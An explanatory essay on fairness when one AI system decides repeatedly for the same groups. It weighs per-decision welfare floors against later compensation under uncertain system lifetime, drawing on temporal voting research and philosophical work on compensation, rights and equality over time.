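# Guaranteeing groups a minimum in every AI decision or repaying their losses later, when the system's lifetime is uncertain

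## Two ways to protect groups when one AI system decides repeatedly

When one AI system makes a long series of decisions for the same groups of people, and the groups want different things, the designer has to choose how to keep any group from losing too often. One way is to guarantee every group a minimum in each decision, but this can rule out the options that do the most good overall. The other is to let a group lose in one decision and favour it in later ones, but the developer may retrain, replace or shut down the system before it makes up for the loss.

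Developers have built most AI assistants to serve one person at a time. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to training, where the data usually give every instruction a single user role and the feedback stage typically reduces everyone's preferences to one score. Organisations now put these models into shared workflows, where several people with different aims instruct the same system and an action that helps one of them may harm another. The paper formulates this problem as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, with somebody outside the model setting the weights. This can settle a single decision, but it does not stop the same users from losing repeatedly.

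That can happen without any ill will. In *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026) imagine people ranking a language model's answers for use in further training. Half of them always prefer the most concise answer, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. If the developer keeps whichever answer has the most first choices, the concise half wins on every prompt. In *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting*, Teh (2026) describes an AI assistant that plans a week of group activities by picking each day's most popular option, which may leave some participants with nothing they enjoy all week. The standard example in *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) is a group of friends choosing a restaurant every week, where a bare majority can decide every dinner.

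Each of these decisions looks defensible alone because the most popular option won, and the exclusion appears only over the sequence. Conversely, a decision that looks lopsided can be part of a sequence that comes out even. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two plans for shipping 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. Under the first, country A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B receives the same in the last two. Under the second, each country receives 10,000 doses every month. Both plans end with 40,000 doses in each country, so an auditor who checks only the final totals can't tell them apart. An auditor who checks after two months would find that the first plan has sent 40,000 doses to A and none to B, which matters because early doses are worth more than late ones to people at risk of falling ill.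 The paper also points out that nobody can judge the fairness of the next shipment from the present state alone, because it depends on who received the earlier ones.

### A weekly choice between two groups

For example, two groups of equal size, A and B, might rely on one AI system that picks one of the same three options for both each week.

| Option | Welfare of A | Welfare of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
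| A's favourite | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B's favourite | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 8 |

*Welfare* here means how well a decision serves a group, expressed as a number that can be compared and added across groups. That is a strong assumption, since a real system has to estimate welfare from ratings, choices or complaints, and a score of 10 may not mean the same thing for different groups.

A system that maximised total welfare week by week would never pick the compromise, because 8 is less than 10. The two favourites would tie, and if the tie-breaking rule put A first, A would collect 520 in a year and B nothing, even though every weekly total would be the maximum of 10.

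A *per-decision floor* is a minimum level of welfare that every group gets in each decision. In the example, any floor above 0 and up to 4 rules out both favourites and leaves only the compromise, so each group gets 4 every week. *Amortised compensation* makes up a group's loss in one decision by favouring that group in later ones, so the guarantee holds only over many decisions. In the example, the system chooses A's favourite one week and B's the next. Each group then averages 5 a week instead of 4, but after A's turn, B is behind until its own turn comes.

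Whether a group has lost anything depends on the *baseline*, the level of welfare against which the designer measures its loss or gain. The *ledger* records how far each group is above or below its baseline so far, and a group's *arrears* are the amount it is still owed at a given moment, according to the ledger. Suppose the baseline is 4 a week, the value of the compromise. After A's first turn, A is at +6 and B is at −4, so B's arrears are 4. After B's turn, both groups are at +2 and neither has arrears. If the baseline is instead 5 a week, the average from taking turns, B's arrears are 5 after the first week and zero after the second. The choice of baseline changes how much B is owed after the first week, even though both groups receive the same amounts in either case.

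The *horizon* is the number of decisions the system will make before its promises lapse. *Stopping risk* is the probability, after any decision, that the system will make no more decisions under the same promises. The horizon can end while the system keeps running if a retrained model no longer uses the old ledger, even if users notice no change.

One more term measures what a decision rule gives up. *Distortion* is the best achievable total or average welfare divided by the welfare the rule achieves, in the worst case consistent with what the rule knows. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapted it from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and applied it to methods for training language models on human preferences. For a decision rule *f*, in simplified notation,

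$$\text{distortion}(f)=\sup_{D}\ \frac{\max_{x} W_D(x)}{W_D(f)}$$

where *D* ranges over all the populations of preferences that fit the rule's information, *x* ranges over the available options, and *W* is average welfare in that population. A distortion of 1 means that the rule loses nothing. If the system knows the payoffs in the table, there is only one population to consider, and always compromising has a distortion of 10/8, or 1.25, while taking turns has a distortion of 1. Systems usually know less than that. From rankings alone, a system would learn that both groups put the compromise second, but not whether the compromise is worth 4 to them, or 1, or 9. Gölz and colleagues prove that some distortion is unavoidable when each person supplies only a single comparison.

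The two measures rank the schemes differently in the example. Taking turns does best on distortion but leaves B with nothing for a week, and total welfare does not show who is waiting.

### Where amortised fairness comes from

In accounting, to amortise a cost is to spread it over several periods. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) brought the word into research on fair rankings. Platforms such as Uber, Airbnb and LinkedIn rank people whose income can depend on being seen, and searchers give most of their attention to the top few places. Two people may have almost the same relevance (the platform's score for how well each suits the search), but only one can be ranked first. If the platform shows the same ranking to many searchers, the lower-ranked person loses a little each time, and the losses add up.

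A single ranking can't be expected to distribute attention in proportion to relevance, so Biega and colleagues required proportionality over the whole series of rankings. Each person's total attention divided by their total relevance should be the same for everyone. A person who gets too little attention in one ranking can then make up for it in a later one by appearing higher than their relevance alone would justify.

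The method keeps two running totals for each person, one for attention and one for relevance. For each new search, an optimisation program reorders the results to reduce the sum of everyone's gaps between the two totals. The new ranking must keep at least a set fraction of the original ranking's quality, which the platform chooses. At 1, the program can only swap people with equal scores, and at 0 it can use any order.

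The running totals are effectively a ledger. The quality limit also sets a minimum for each decision, but it protects the searchers. The people being ranked have no guaranteed minimum in any one search and depend entirely on later ones. Biega and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in how the method measures unfairness. It adds up the gaps regardless of how they are spread across individuals, so ten people short by 1 each count the same as one person short by 10. The program needs no forecast of future searches, but it does not guarantee that there will be any.

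### Temporal fairness in work on AI

*The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) links amortised fairness to repeated collective decisions, such as a platform choosing one creator to feature each day or one job posting each week. Picking the option with the most support in every round maximises total welfare, but it can mean that a sizeable part of the population never gets an option it approves.

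The closest treatment for AI is a short position paper, *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024). They note that when preferences conflict, any one decision aligns the system with only some of the people it affects, but later actions can reduce the disparity. A system that reflects different people's values at different times has what they call temporal pluralism. They propose scoring a sequence of decisions by how well each person has done at chosen checkpoints, which could come only at the end, at regular intervals, or after every step. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends and is scored on each friend's record after every ten dinners. More frequent checkpoints leave less room for anyone to fall behind, and they accept that a high score at every step may be difficult or impossible. They leave open which scheme a designer should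 adopt and do not consider a system that ends early.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, ask more broadly how the people affected by AI systems could collectively control them. They treat a deployed system as a voting rule that takes in a request and its stakeholders' stated preferences and returns one outcome. Since it is often impossible to satisfy all those preferences, they ask whether the system systematically disregards some stakeholders over time. They consider it highly desirable for AI to balance interests over a sequence of decisions, which voting research calls temporal fairness. Their example is a chatbot that helps secondary school students find university programmes. One answer that leaves out a suitable university proves little, but repeatedly leaving it out when its programmes fit the question violates temporal fairness.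 For groups, they suggest proportionality, under which a group that makes up a given percentage of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least that percentage of the decisions. Ideally, they add, a mechanism would also account for how strongly each outcome affects each stakeholder.

The discussion is brief and proposes no mechanism. Bachmann and colleagues note that the exact form of proportionality depends on the setting, including whether the sequence has a fixed or variable length, and they suggest exploring how auditors' frameworks could include temporal fairness. They also don't count whoever controls the system, typically a company, as a stakeholder. That makes sense for their model, but the company also decides whether the system runs long enough for groups' earlier losses to be made up.

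Little published work addresses the specific choice between guaranteeing groups a minimum in every decision and compensating them over time when an AI system's lifetime is uncertain, so a designer has to draw on other fields. Voting theory offers exact guarantees for groups over many rounds. Research on resource sharing offers ways to track credit and debt. For example, *Credit Fairness* (2026) has members of a shared pool carry a balance from round to round, and guarantees a member in debt only its usual share minus the debt. Law has long dealt with when a payment makes good a loss and who must honour an obligation after its maker has gone. Moral philosophers have argued over whether a benefit at one time can cancel a harm at another, and whether it matters that the same person receives both.

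### When the sequence breaks off

Many of the borrowed guarantees assume that the length of the sequence is known. Teh's analysis of the price of proportional representation assumes a fixed number of rounds and gives the rule every round's preferences in advance. According to *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations* (2026), one earlier line of results on repeated allocation, for three or more people and a fixed number of days, guarantees fairness only on the last day, and only if the number of days is a multiple of the number of people.

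How much it helps to know the number of rounds depends on the guarantee. Hazon and colleagues distinguish *offline* rules, which have all preferences in advance, from *semi-online* rules, which have only the number of rounds, and *online* rules, which have neither. One modest guarantee gives at least one favourable round to any sufficiently large group whose members, in every round, all place a common option among their first few choices. It is always possible to meet this guarantee with a semi-online rule, but not with an online one. Another guarantee, for groups whose members all rank the same set of options above the rest, can be met without any knowledge of the future.

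Even a guarantee that holds whenever the system stops may give B little. The usual proportional standard entitles a group whose members agree in every round to its share of the rounds, rounded down. B is half the population, so after one week it is entitled to half a round, rounded down to zero. If the system gives A its favourite that week and then shuts down, it has met the standard, even though A has 10 and B has nothing. The compromise would have given B 4.

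If the turns alternate weekly, B is at risk only briefly. After three weeks B has 10, whereas always compromising would have given it 12. After five weeks it has 20 either way, and from then on taking turns never leaves it worse off. Longer turns are riskier. If A has the first half of the year and B the second, a shutdown after 26 weeks leaves A with 260 and B with nothing, while the compromise would have given each of them 104. Whether B should accept this arrangement depends on how likely the system is to last, and B usually has no say in that. Taking turns also leaves open what happens to B's claim if the system stops before B's turn.

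## Deciding which losses may be made good later

Some losses would be wrong to impose now and make good later, even if B could be certain that the system would last long enough to do so. A group that doesn't get its choice of restaurant this week can have it next week, but people who lose their homes, or their freedom to meet, may get nothing comparable from a favourable decision next year. Before the system starts recording losses to make good later, its designer has to decide which ones may be included. Most of the philosophical work on this question concerns what one person or a government may do to an individual. Much of it also applies to an AI system that decides for groups, although it is harder to establish what a group has agreed to.

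### Crossing a boundary and paying afterwards

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which defends a state limited to protecting individual rights, Nozick (1974) pictured each person's rights as a boundary around them. He asked whether others may cross that boundary as long as they compensate the person afterwards. He defined a payment as *fully compensating* someone if it leaves them no worse off than they would have been if nobody had crossed the boundary.

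This leaves open whether the baseline for someone whose position was already getting worse is where they stood or where they were heading. It also leaves open the date of the comparison. People get over losses, so an amount that satisfies them years later may be less than they would have demanded at the time, and Nozick points out that using the later date would encourage crossings. This is a reason to set the size of a group's arrears in the ledger at the time of the loss rather than at repayment.

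One of Nozick's reasons for not allowing every compensated crossing is fear. Someone who slips, breaks an arm and collects $2,000 may feel that the money covers it. But if a stranger announces that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will probably spend the month on edge. You would fear the broken arm even if you counted the injury and the payment together as a gain. People who are never attacked can feel this fear too, and they receive no payment because nothing has happened to them. By contrast, Nozick would not spend the month worrying that somebody might take his car for a while and fully pay him for it.

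He concedes that the argument fails if the duty to pay would deter enough attacks to leave people unafraid. Amortised compensation doesn't deter, because the system imposes the loss deliberately and plans to repay it later. Fear is therefore a reason not to rely on later repayment for losses that people dread, such as arrest or public humiliation, but it is only a weak reason when the loss is a late dinner or a second-choice restaurant.

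Nozick also asks who keeps the gain. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for permission to do something, and the person with the right to refuse would accept $60. Any price in between benefits both, but full compensation is only $60, so the buyer keeps the whole $40 gain. The same can happen in the weekly example. If the compromise is the baseline, the system owes B an average of 4 a week. It could deliver that by choosing B's favourite in two weeks out of every five, which would leave A with an average of 6. B would have no arrears at the end of each five-week cycle, but A would keep the whole gain from giving up the compromise. Taking turns would split that gain, giving each group an average of 5. Nozick's alternative is *market compensation*, the price the two sides would have agreed on beforehand, and he thinks letting them negotiate is the best way to discover it.

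Full compensation requires that the people who lose are actually compensated, but the test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 does not. A change passes their test if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they do so. When the system moves from the compromise to A's favourite, A gains 6 and B loses 4, so A could make up B's loss and keep 2. The move passes the test every week, even if B never receives anything. Goodin (2010), in *Theories of compensation*, describes compensation as a way to right what would otherwise count as wrongful injuries, and compensation that is merely possible does not right them. Hicks defended the test by suggesting that, over enough decisions, gains and losses would probably spread until nearly everyone came out ahead. This is amortised compensation with no record of what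 each group is owed, and it fails in the cases that matter most here, where the same group keeps losing because it is always outvoted or always second in a tie.

Paying people for a loss also doesn't give them a say in whether to accept it. Nozick objects that letting people infringe others' rights as long as they compensate them treats people as means, and that people are worse off for knowing that others may upset their plans arbitrarily. He also worries that whoever imposes a loss can't be sure of being able to pay for it, which applies directly to AI systems.

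He still doesn't forbid every crossing. He thinks an act may sometimes go ahead with compensation if asking first is impossible or very expensive, nobody fears the act and its benefits are large, though he admits that he has not found a precise principle. When an AI system already collects people's preferences, it is hard to argue that asking them is too expensive, at least for decisions that recur. Getting every member of a large group to agree may still be too expensive.

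Nozick's own premises allow a reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* distinguishes a *property rule*, which forbids interference without the holder's consent, however much others pay, from a *liability rule*, which allows interference as long as the loss is made up. If rights exist to stop some people from bearing net losses for the benefit of others, a liability rule is enough. But it would also permit interference that leaves people better off against their will, which Nozick wanted to exclude. Later in the book he treats a right as the right to decide. On that view, the entry says, compensation may counteract the loss of welfare but not the wrong of using the person. A designer who accepts the liability rule can defer any loss that the system can measure and repay, while one who accepts the property rule needs consent for every loss that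 involves a right.

### Losses that are justified but leave a debt

Amortised compensation assumes that a system can be right to impose a loss and still owe something for it. In the philosopher Joel Feinberg's best-known example, a backpacker caught in an unexpected blizzard survives for three days by breaking into a locked cabin, eating the food and burning the furniture. Most people agree that he was right to do this and that he owes the owner compensation.

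Loren Lomasky examines the case in a chapter of Chapman's *Compensatory Justice* (1991). He starts from a distinction that Feinberg borrowed from Judith Thomson. Someone *infringes* a right by bringing about what the right forbids, and *violates* it only if doing so is also wrong. The backpacker infringed the owner's right without violating it. The distinction gives a name to the entries that belong on a ledger, but Lomasky thinks it explains little. If everything depends on whether the person acted wrongly, knowing that they infringed a right seems to add nothing, much as knowing that someone crossed a street doesn't tell us whether they were jaywalking.

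Philip Montague concluded instead that the backpacker owes nothing if he acted permissibly, because it would be implausible to put him in the same position as a vandal. Lomasky replies that rights exist so that people can pursue their own projects without interference, and a person who would die by respecting someone's property has lost the reason to respect it. Once the storm has passed, both people again have reason to respect each other's property, and the backpacker owes payment for the damage because it restores the terms they must both live under. This explanation suits a system that decides repeatedly for the same groups, since they too have to go on sharing it.

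Lomasky's variations on the story show how narrow the backpacker's excuse is. In one, the backpacker enjoys danger and sets out whenever he hears of a storm. This is his forty-third break-in, and he has paid generously after each of the others. Lomasky judges that he wrongs the owner, because he could easily have avoided needing to break in. A developer that can predict its system will keep overriding the same group, and has time to design it differently, is more like this man than like Feinberg's original backpacker.

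In another version, a commercial refuge stands next to the cabin and charges about ten times what the damage would cost. The backpacker can afford it, so he has to use it. His excuse returns only if the refuge charges 80% of everything he owns and will ever earn. In the weekly example, the compromise corresponds to the refuge. Choosing it lowers total welfare by only 2 points out of 10, so if B's loss affected a right, the compromise would remove the excuse for choosing A's favourite.

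If the backpacker avoids the expensive refuge, breaks into the cabin and pays the owner triple damages, he has still wronged her, even if she is pleased with the result. Guessing that she would have agreed does not excuse him either. Lomasky imagines knowing that someone would gladly take $10,000 to let him paint a moustache on their portrait of Kant. He still may not deposit the money in their account and start painting. Similarly, an AI system may predict from a group's past behaviour that it would accept a later favour. That prediction is useful for deciding what to offer, but it does not replace the group's answer.

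Gerald Gaus, in the same volume, goes further and separates harms from wrongs. As Chapman summarises him, a payment can make good a harm, but a wrong shows disrespect for a person as a moral agent, and no transfer of resources can put that right. If Gaus is correct, the reason for a loss matters as well as its size. A system that gives B its second choice because the groups are taking turns has at most harmed B's interests. If it does so because it counts B's members as less important, it has wronged them, and later favours cannot make up for that.

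### Losses that another benefit can't replace

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls ranked a short list of basic liberties above all economic and social advantages. They include the vote, freedom of speech and assembly, freedom of conscience and freedom from arbitrary arrest. A society may restrict one of them only for the sake of liberty itself, so higher incomes or better services can't make up for the loss. Rawls argued that people choosing principles for their society, without knowing their own place in it, would not risk losing something like freedom of conscience, because they might turn out to have convictions they could not give up.

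The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected to Rawls in 1973 that some people might reasonably trade political liberties they had little wish to use for a large material gain. Rawls had allowed the basic liberties to be restricted in a society too poor for people to make effective use of them, if the restrictions were necessary to reach conditions in which everyone could enjoy those liberties. Even then, people later receive the same liberty they went without. Nothing Rawls permitted would cover an AI system that limited a group's freedom of assembly this year and gave it better bus services next year.

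Goodin's distinction applies to a much wider range of losses. Compensation can give people the means to pursue the same ends as before, or it can help them pursue different ends that leave them equally well off overall. Suppose a library system cuts its budget for large-print books. Restoring the budget next year would let the people who relied on those books return to reading. Free concert tickets might give them as much enjoyment, but they would have to pursue something other than reading.

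Favouring a group on another matter usually compensates it with a substitute, such as concert tickets for lost books. A ledger that records only welfare points hides the change, because 10 points from concerts cancel 10 points from books. Goodin argues in his chapter of Chapman's volume that compensation protects people's expectations and the plans and projects they built around them. A substitute that scores equally well can still leave those plans ruined. Elizabeth Anderson replies in the same volume that this is too simple, since compensation also provides for people's basic needs and promotes their autonomy. On either account, a ledger should record what a group lost as well as how much. If the group prefers the substitute, most of the problem disappears, which is another reason to ask what it prefers.

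### An equal chance at the outset

A designer might justify B's loss by saying that the system tossed a fair coin to decide who would go first. Philosophers have examined such answers within *contractualism*, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an action is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The theory compares individuals' complaints one by one rather than adding them up. On this view, it would be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

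Contractualists disagree about risk. *Ex ante* contractualists consider each person's position before the outcome, and discount a possible loss by how unlikely it is. *Ex post* contractualists give full weight to a loss that somebody will foreseeably suffer, even if nobody yet knows who.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) sets out Johann Frick's argument for the ex ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. If a healthy life counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, the safe vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the risky one 9.99. If every child gets the risky vaccine, about 1,000 will die from the virus, but the person choosing it can truthfully tell each child that it was the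 better prospect for them.

The coin toss has a similar defence. If the system tosses once and gives the winner its favourite every week for a year, each group can expect an average of 260 points before the toss, compared with 208 from always compromising. Under ex ante contractualism, the toss is therefore better than compromising, although it leaves one group with nothing all year. It is also exactly as good as weekly turns, which give both groups 260 for certain. The toss provides an *expected guarantee*, which holds only on average over a lottery, while turns provide a *realised guarantee*, which holds for what actually happens, as long as the system lasts the year.

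Rüger's counterexample to the ex ante view is a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, where heavy glass will stop the bullets but crack and disfigure the people inside, leaving each with a welfare of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected welfare is 9.62 if the villain kills one of them and 9.52 if he disfigures 25, so on the ex ante view you should let one die. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change what is right. The two sides disagree about whether ignorance of who will lose reduces what we owe that person.

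*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a middle position, under which the discount should depend on objective risk and not on what people know. The difference would matter if a developer had already secretly chosen a date to retire the system. Repayment would still look likely to the groups, but any group whose turn came after that date would have no chance of receiving it, and the groups' ignorance would not justify the loss.

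Another weakness of the ex ante view is how little it can repay people who are harmed. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses an Amish farmer, Jeb, who never flies and loses an arm when debris falls from a passing plane. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so about ten injuries are foreseeable. If a complaint is weaker when the harm is less likely, the compensation owed for it is also smaller. Supposing that $1 million would compensate for an arm, the ex ante view would give everyone under the flight paths, including Jeb, $1. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection and argues that Jeb should be compensated for the harm he actually suffers.

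Nozick gave a partial answer when he noted that people paid for bearing a risk could pool their payments. Ten million people with $1 each could give ten victims $1 million each. But somebody has to organise the pool before the accident, and after losing the toss, B can pool only with A.

Critics of the ex post view usually object that it would ban air travel, since no passenger's convenience outweighs a severed arm. Endörfer argues that the view is less restrictive than they suppose, partly because the prospect of compensation can weaken the victim's complaint. By the same reasoning, a system could let group B lose first if repayment is secure. Giving each group an equal chance of going first can make the order fair, but the group that goes second still has a claim to its turn.

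### Why most losses can still wait

The objections based on rights apply only when a decision affects a right, but most decisions by a shared assistant affect only interests. Nozick himself adds that an act must cross the boundary of someone's rights, not just make them worse off, before the question of prohibiting it arises. In an example from Lomasky's chapter, a baker drives a competitor out of business by making a better doughnut. The competitor is worse off, perhaps badly so, but has no claim to compensation. Similarly, nobody has a right to choose the restaurant every week. If a group loses that choice, the system needs a fair way to share it, and the case for repayment rests on fairness between the groups rather than on any injury.

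Taking turns is a familiar way to be fair when people can't all have what they want at once. Housemates rotate chores, and European Union member states rotate the presidency of the EU's Council every six months. The countries that are waiting are not considered victims, since they know the order in advance, expect to receive the same thing, and accepted the arrangement when they joined.

A shared decision also differs from Nozick's typical case, in which one person could leave another alone. Rabinowitz (1977), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, observes that Nozick builds his theory from encounters between individuals without institutions, which makes him reluctant to enforce any principle that only a public rule can satisfy. A shared park needs a public rule about its hours even if some visitors never agree to one. Keeping the park closed until everyone consents would also be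 a decision, and would leave some visitors worse off.

A floor can also lower everyone's total. In the weekly example, each group ends the year with 52 fewer points if the system always compromises than if the groups take turns. The floor protects B from a bad week, but B might reasonably refuse that protection if it had the choice.

These arguments are strongest for small losses that soon end. An interest that can wait once can't necessarily wait indefinitely. Nozick's discussion of risk explains why repetition matters. A single act may be too unlikely to hurt anyone to cause alarm, but many such acts together are worth fearing. Similarly, losing one choice of restaurant is trivial, but a group that has lost fifty in a row may reasonably conclude that the system does not take it seriously.

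### Testing a loss before deferring it

A designer can combine these arguments into a test with four questions. Is the loss reversible? If not, can favouring the group later serve the same purpose? Will the people affected have their basic needs met and their basic liberties intact while they wait? Have they agreed to wait, knowing that the system may stop before it repays them?

The system should first check whether a loss would take people below the threshold. If it would, the system should not impose the loss with a plan to repay them later, however generous the repayment. Above the threshold, the system may repay a reversible or replaceable loss later, but should ask the group first whenever that is practical. A loss that is neither reversible nor replaceable needs the group's agreement. Nozick would object to giving the threshold this priority, since he thought that people may consent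 to almost anything that affects only themselves. The stricter rule is safer for groups because those who agree on a group's behalf are often not the members who would suffer most.

| Question | Park opening hours | Benefits refusal | Surveillance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the loss reversible? | No, but it is small | Partly, through back pay | No |
| Can later favour serve the same purpose? | Usually | Not after an eviction | No |
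| Do people stay above the threshold? | Yes | Often not | No, if they fear to speak or meet |
| Have they agreed to wait? | The city can ask them | Unlikely | Some can't agree for the rest |
| May the system defer the loss? | Yes | No | No |

Suppose a city has enough staff to keep its park open either early, for runners, or late, for teenagers who play football, but not both. An AI system could favour the runners one month and the teenagers the next. The group that misses out can use the park for the same purpose a month later, and the wait threatens no one's basic needs. Repaying the loss later would not work for a religious group that needs the park for a festival on a fixed date, because another evening would not replace it. The system should either keep that date free for the group or get its agreement to give the date up.

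Back pay may not make up for a wrongly refused benefit, even though the benefit itself is money. If an AI system wrongly rejects a claim for housing support, the agency can send the full amount with interest six months later, but by then the claimant may have missed the rent and lost their home. Favouring other claimants from the same group would be worse still, because the money would go to people who had lost nothing. The system therefore shouldn't reject valid claims with the intention of approving more later, though the agency still owes compensation when a claim is rejected by mistake. A correct refusal creates no debt, because the claimant's loss is measured against what the rules entitle them to.

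A surveillance rule fails almost every test. Suppose an AI system chooses which neighbourhood the police will watch with facial-recognition cameras, and the plan is to spread the burden by moving the cameras every year. People who stayed away from a political meeting because of the cameras cannot attend it later, when the police are watching someone else. Better street lighting would not make up for the loss either, because it serves a different purpose, and Rawls would reject the exchange even if residents valued the lighting more. Rotation may add to the harm, since people in neighbourhoods that have not yet had the cameras have reason to fear them too. An immediate threat to life might justify a short period of surveillance, for much the same reason that the blizzard justified the break-in. The police would then have to show that no less intrusive method was available, and the people they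 had watched would have a claim against the police as soon as the emergency was over.

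## Checking that the people repaid are the people who lost

Even when repayment can wait, the system has to repay the people who bore the loss, and a ledger that lists only groups can't show whether it has. Suppose the city sets its park's opening hours to suit the runners one year and the teenage footballers the next. By then, some of the teenagers who missed out will have moved away or given up football, and younger ones will have taken their place. The ledger would show that the teenagers are owed nothing, because as a group they have had their turn.

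### One person's loss and another's gain

Philosophers discuss this problem as the *separateness of persons*. Most people accept that a loss now can be worth a larger benefit to themselves later. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* gives the example of a visit to the dentist, which is unpleasant but saves the same person from worse pain. Utilitarians, who judge actions by total welfare, reason about a whole society in the same way, so they may accept a loss to one person to prevent a greater loss to someone else. Rawls objected that this treats different people as if they were one. Unlike the dental patient, a person who loses so that others can gain may get nothing in return.

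A group ledger merges people in the same way on a smaller scale. It counts gains to B's members in June against losses to B's members in January, as if one person had experienced both.

*Sacrifice and separate persons* (2005) quotes R. M. Hare's reply that utilitarians do respect separate persons. He argued that caring equally about everyone means giving their interests equal weight, much as a prudent person treats his own present and future interests. A designer who accepts this reply can let one group member's gain offset another's loss. But then group A's gains can also offset group B's losses, which leaves little reason to keep separate accounts for the two groups. If the designer instead holds that a benefit to A doesn't make up for a loss to B, the same reasoning rules out offsetting one B member's loss with another's gain.

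### How quickly turnover weakens repayment

Suppose B has 1,000 members. One decision leaves each of them 4 points below the baseline, and 20 decisions later the system gives every current member an extra 4 points. Between one decision and the next, 1% of the members leave and newcomers take their places. If everyone is equally likely to leave, the share of the original members who remain is

$$(1-q)^n = 0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

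where *q* is the share who leave each time and *n* is the number of decisions before repayment. The repayment reaches about 818 of the people who lost. Another 182 members receive 4 points each for a loss they never bore, and the 182 people who left receive nothing. The ledger balances, with 4,000 points lost and 4,000 repaid, but 728 of those points went to the wrong people. A larger repayment wouldn't solve this, because the extra would also go to current members.

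| Decisions before repayment | Share of losers still present if 1% leave each time | Share if 5% leave each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |

If 1% of members leave per decision and decisions are weekly, about 41% of the original members leave within a year. The calculation may also underestimate how many people leave, since those who keep losing have more reason to leave than others. If the loss raises the rate to 2%, only about two thirds of the people who bore it remain after 20 decisions.

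Repayment can leave some people short even if nobody leaves the group. Suppose the same 4,000-point loss falls on 100 members, who lose 40 points each. Giving 4 points to each of the group's 1,000 members repays the group's total loss but leaves each of those 100 people 36 points short.

### Groups that outlast their members

A system may also owe something to a group itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* describes Peter French's distinction between *aggregates*, such as the people at a bus stop, and *conglomerates*, such as the Red Cross, which have rules and offices and remain the same organisation as people come and go. If a city's booking system turns a choir away from a hall, it can repay the choir with a later booking even if half the singers are new, but the singers who have left still missed their concert.

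It is harder to say whether groups that share an identity, such as the speakers of a minority language, can hold rights as groups. They usually have no rules for making decisions together, and the entry reports Adina Preda's view that only their members can hold rights. Other philosophers think a group can hold rights if its interests are more than the sum of its members' interests. On the *collective* conception in *Group rights and shared interests*, the members hold a right jointly, and the group does not exist separately from them. Nobody could then collect a repayment on behalf of members who have left.

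There is still a good argument for keeping accounts for identity groups. Young's *Status Inequality and Social Groups* discusses an essay by the legal scholar Owen Fiss, who argued that the equal protection clause of the US constitution should guard against harm to a group's status. If a city's AI system leaves a minority language off public signs year after year, it may lower the standing of everyone who speaks that language, including people who arrive later. Adding the language to the signs can then help newcomers who weren't there when it was left off. Harm to the group's standing needs its own entry in the accounts, because repairing it doesn't repay speakers who moved away for the years when they couldn't read the signs.

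Groups that share only a preference are aggregates, and they can dissolve when members change their minds, even if nobody leaves. In the earlier example of people ranking a language model's answers, a sixth of them preferred the most cautious answer and never got it. Suppose the developer repays this group with cautious answers next year, when a third of its members have come to prefer detailed ones. Those members lose twice, first when they wanted caution and again when they want detail. This leaves them worse off than a member who left, who only misses the repayment. The developer should therefore record which people lost and ask them what they want now before repaying them.

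Most people also belong to several groups, so every group can break even while many individuals don't. For example, a company might use an AI system to assign holidays and keep one ledger for each shift and each site. Suppose the four combinations of shift and site have equal numbers of staff, with these balances:

| | Day shift | Night shift | Average for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | +4 | −4 | 0 |
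| Warehouse | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| Average for the shift | 0 | 0 | |

All four ledgers show zero, but half the staff are behind. The company could add a ledger for each combination of characteristics, but if it tracked more characteristics, it would soon be keeping accounts for groups of one or two people. When groups overlap, a system can also repay someone twice for the same loss, once through each ledger.

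### When the same person loses and then gains

Suppose instead that B's membership never changes and the system repays every member in full. Whether the later gain cancels the earlier loss depends on the period over which people should be equal.

*Complete-lives egalitarianism* compares what people receive over their whole lives. Wagland cites the philosopher Thomas Nagel as one of its supporters. Cass (2023), in *Relational and Distributive Equality*, gives three reasons why it has been the orthodox view. People remain the same person throughout their lives, inequality at one moment may reflect earlier choices, and any shorter period is hard to justify. This view permits amortised compensation and requires no per-decision floor. Taken strictly, it doesn't require the system that imposed a loss to repay it, since something else in the person's life might make up the difference.

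McKerlie (1989), in *Equality and time*, challenged the view that equality over whole lives is enough with the example of a feudal society in which two castes swap places every twenty years. Each dominates the other for the same total time, so their lives are equal overall, but the arrangement still seems unjust. Galanis and Veneziani (2017), in *Equality of when?*, give a numerical example of such a swap. Over four periods, one party has 10, 10, 0 and 0, while the other has 0, 0, 10 and 10. Both end with 20, but they are 10 apart in every period.

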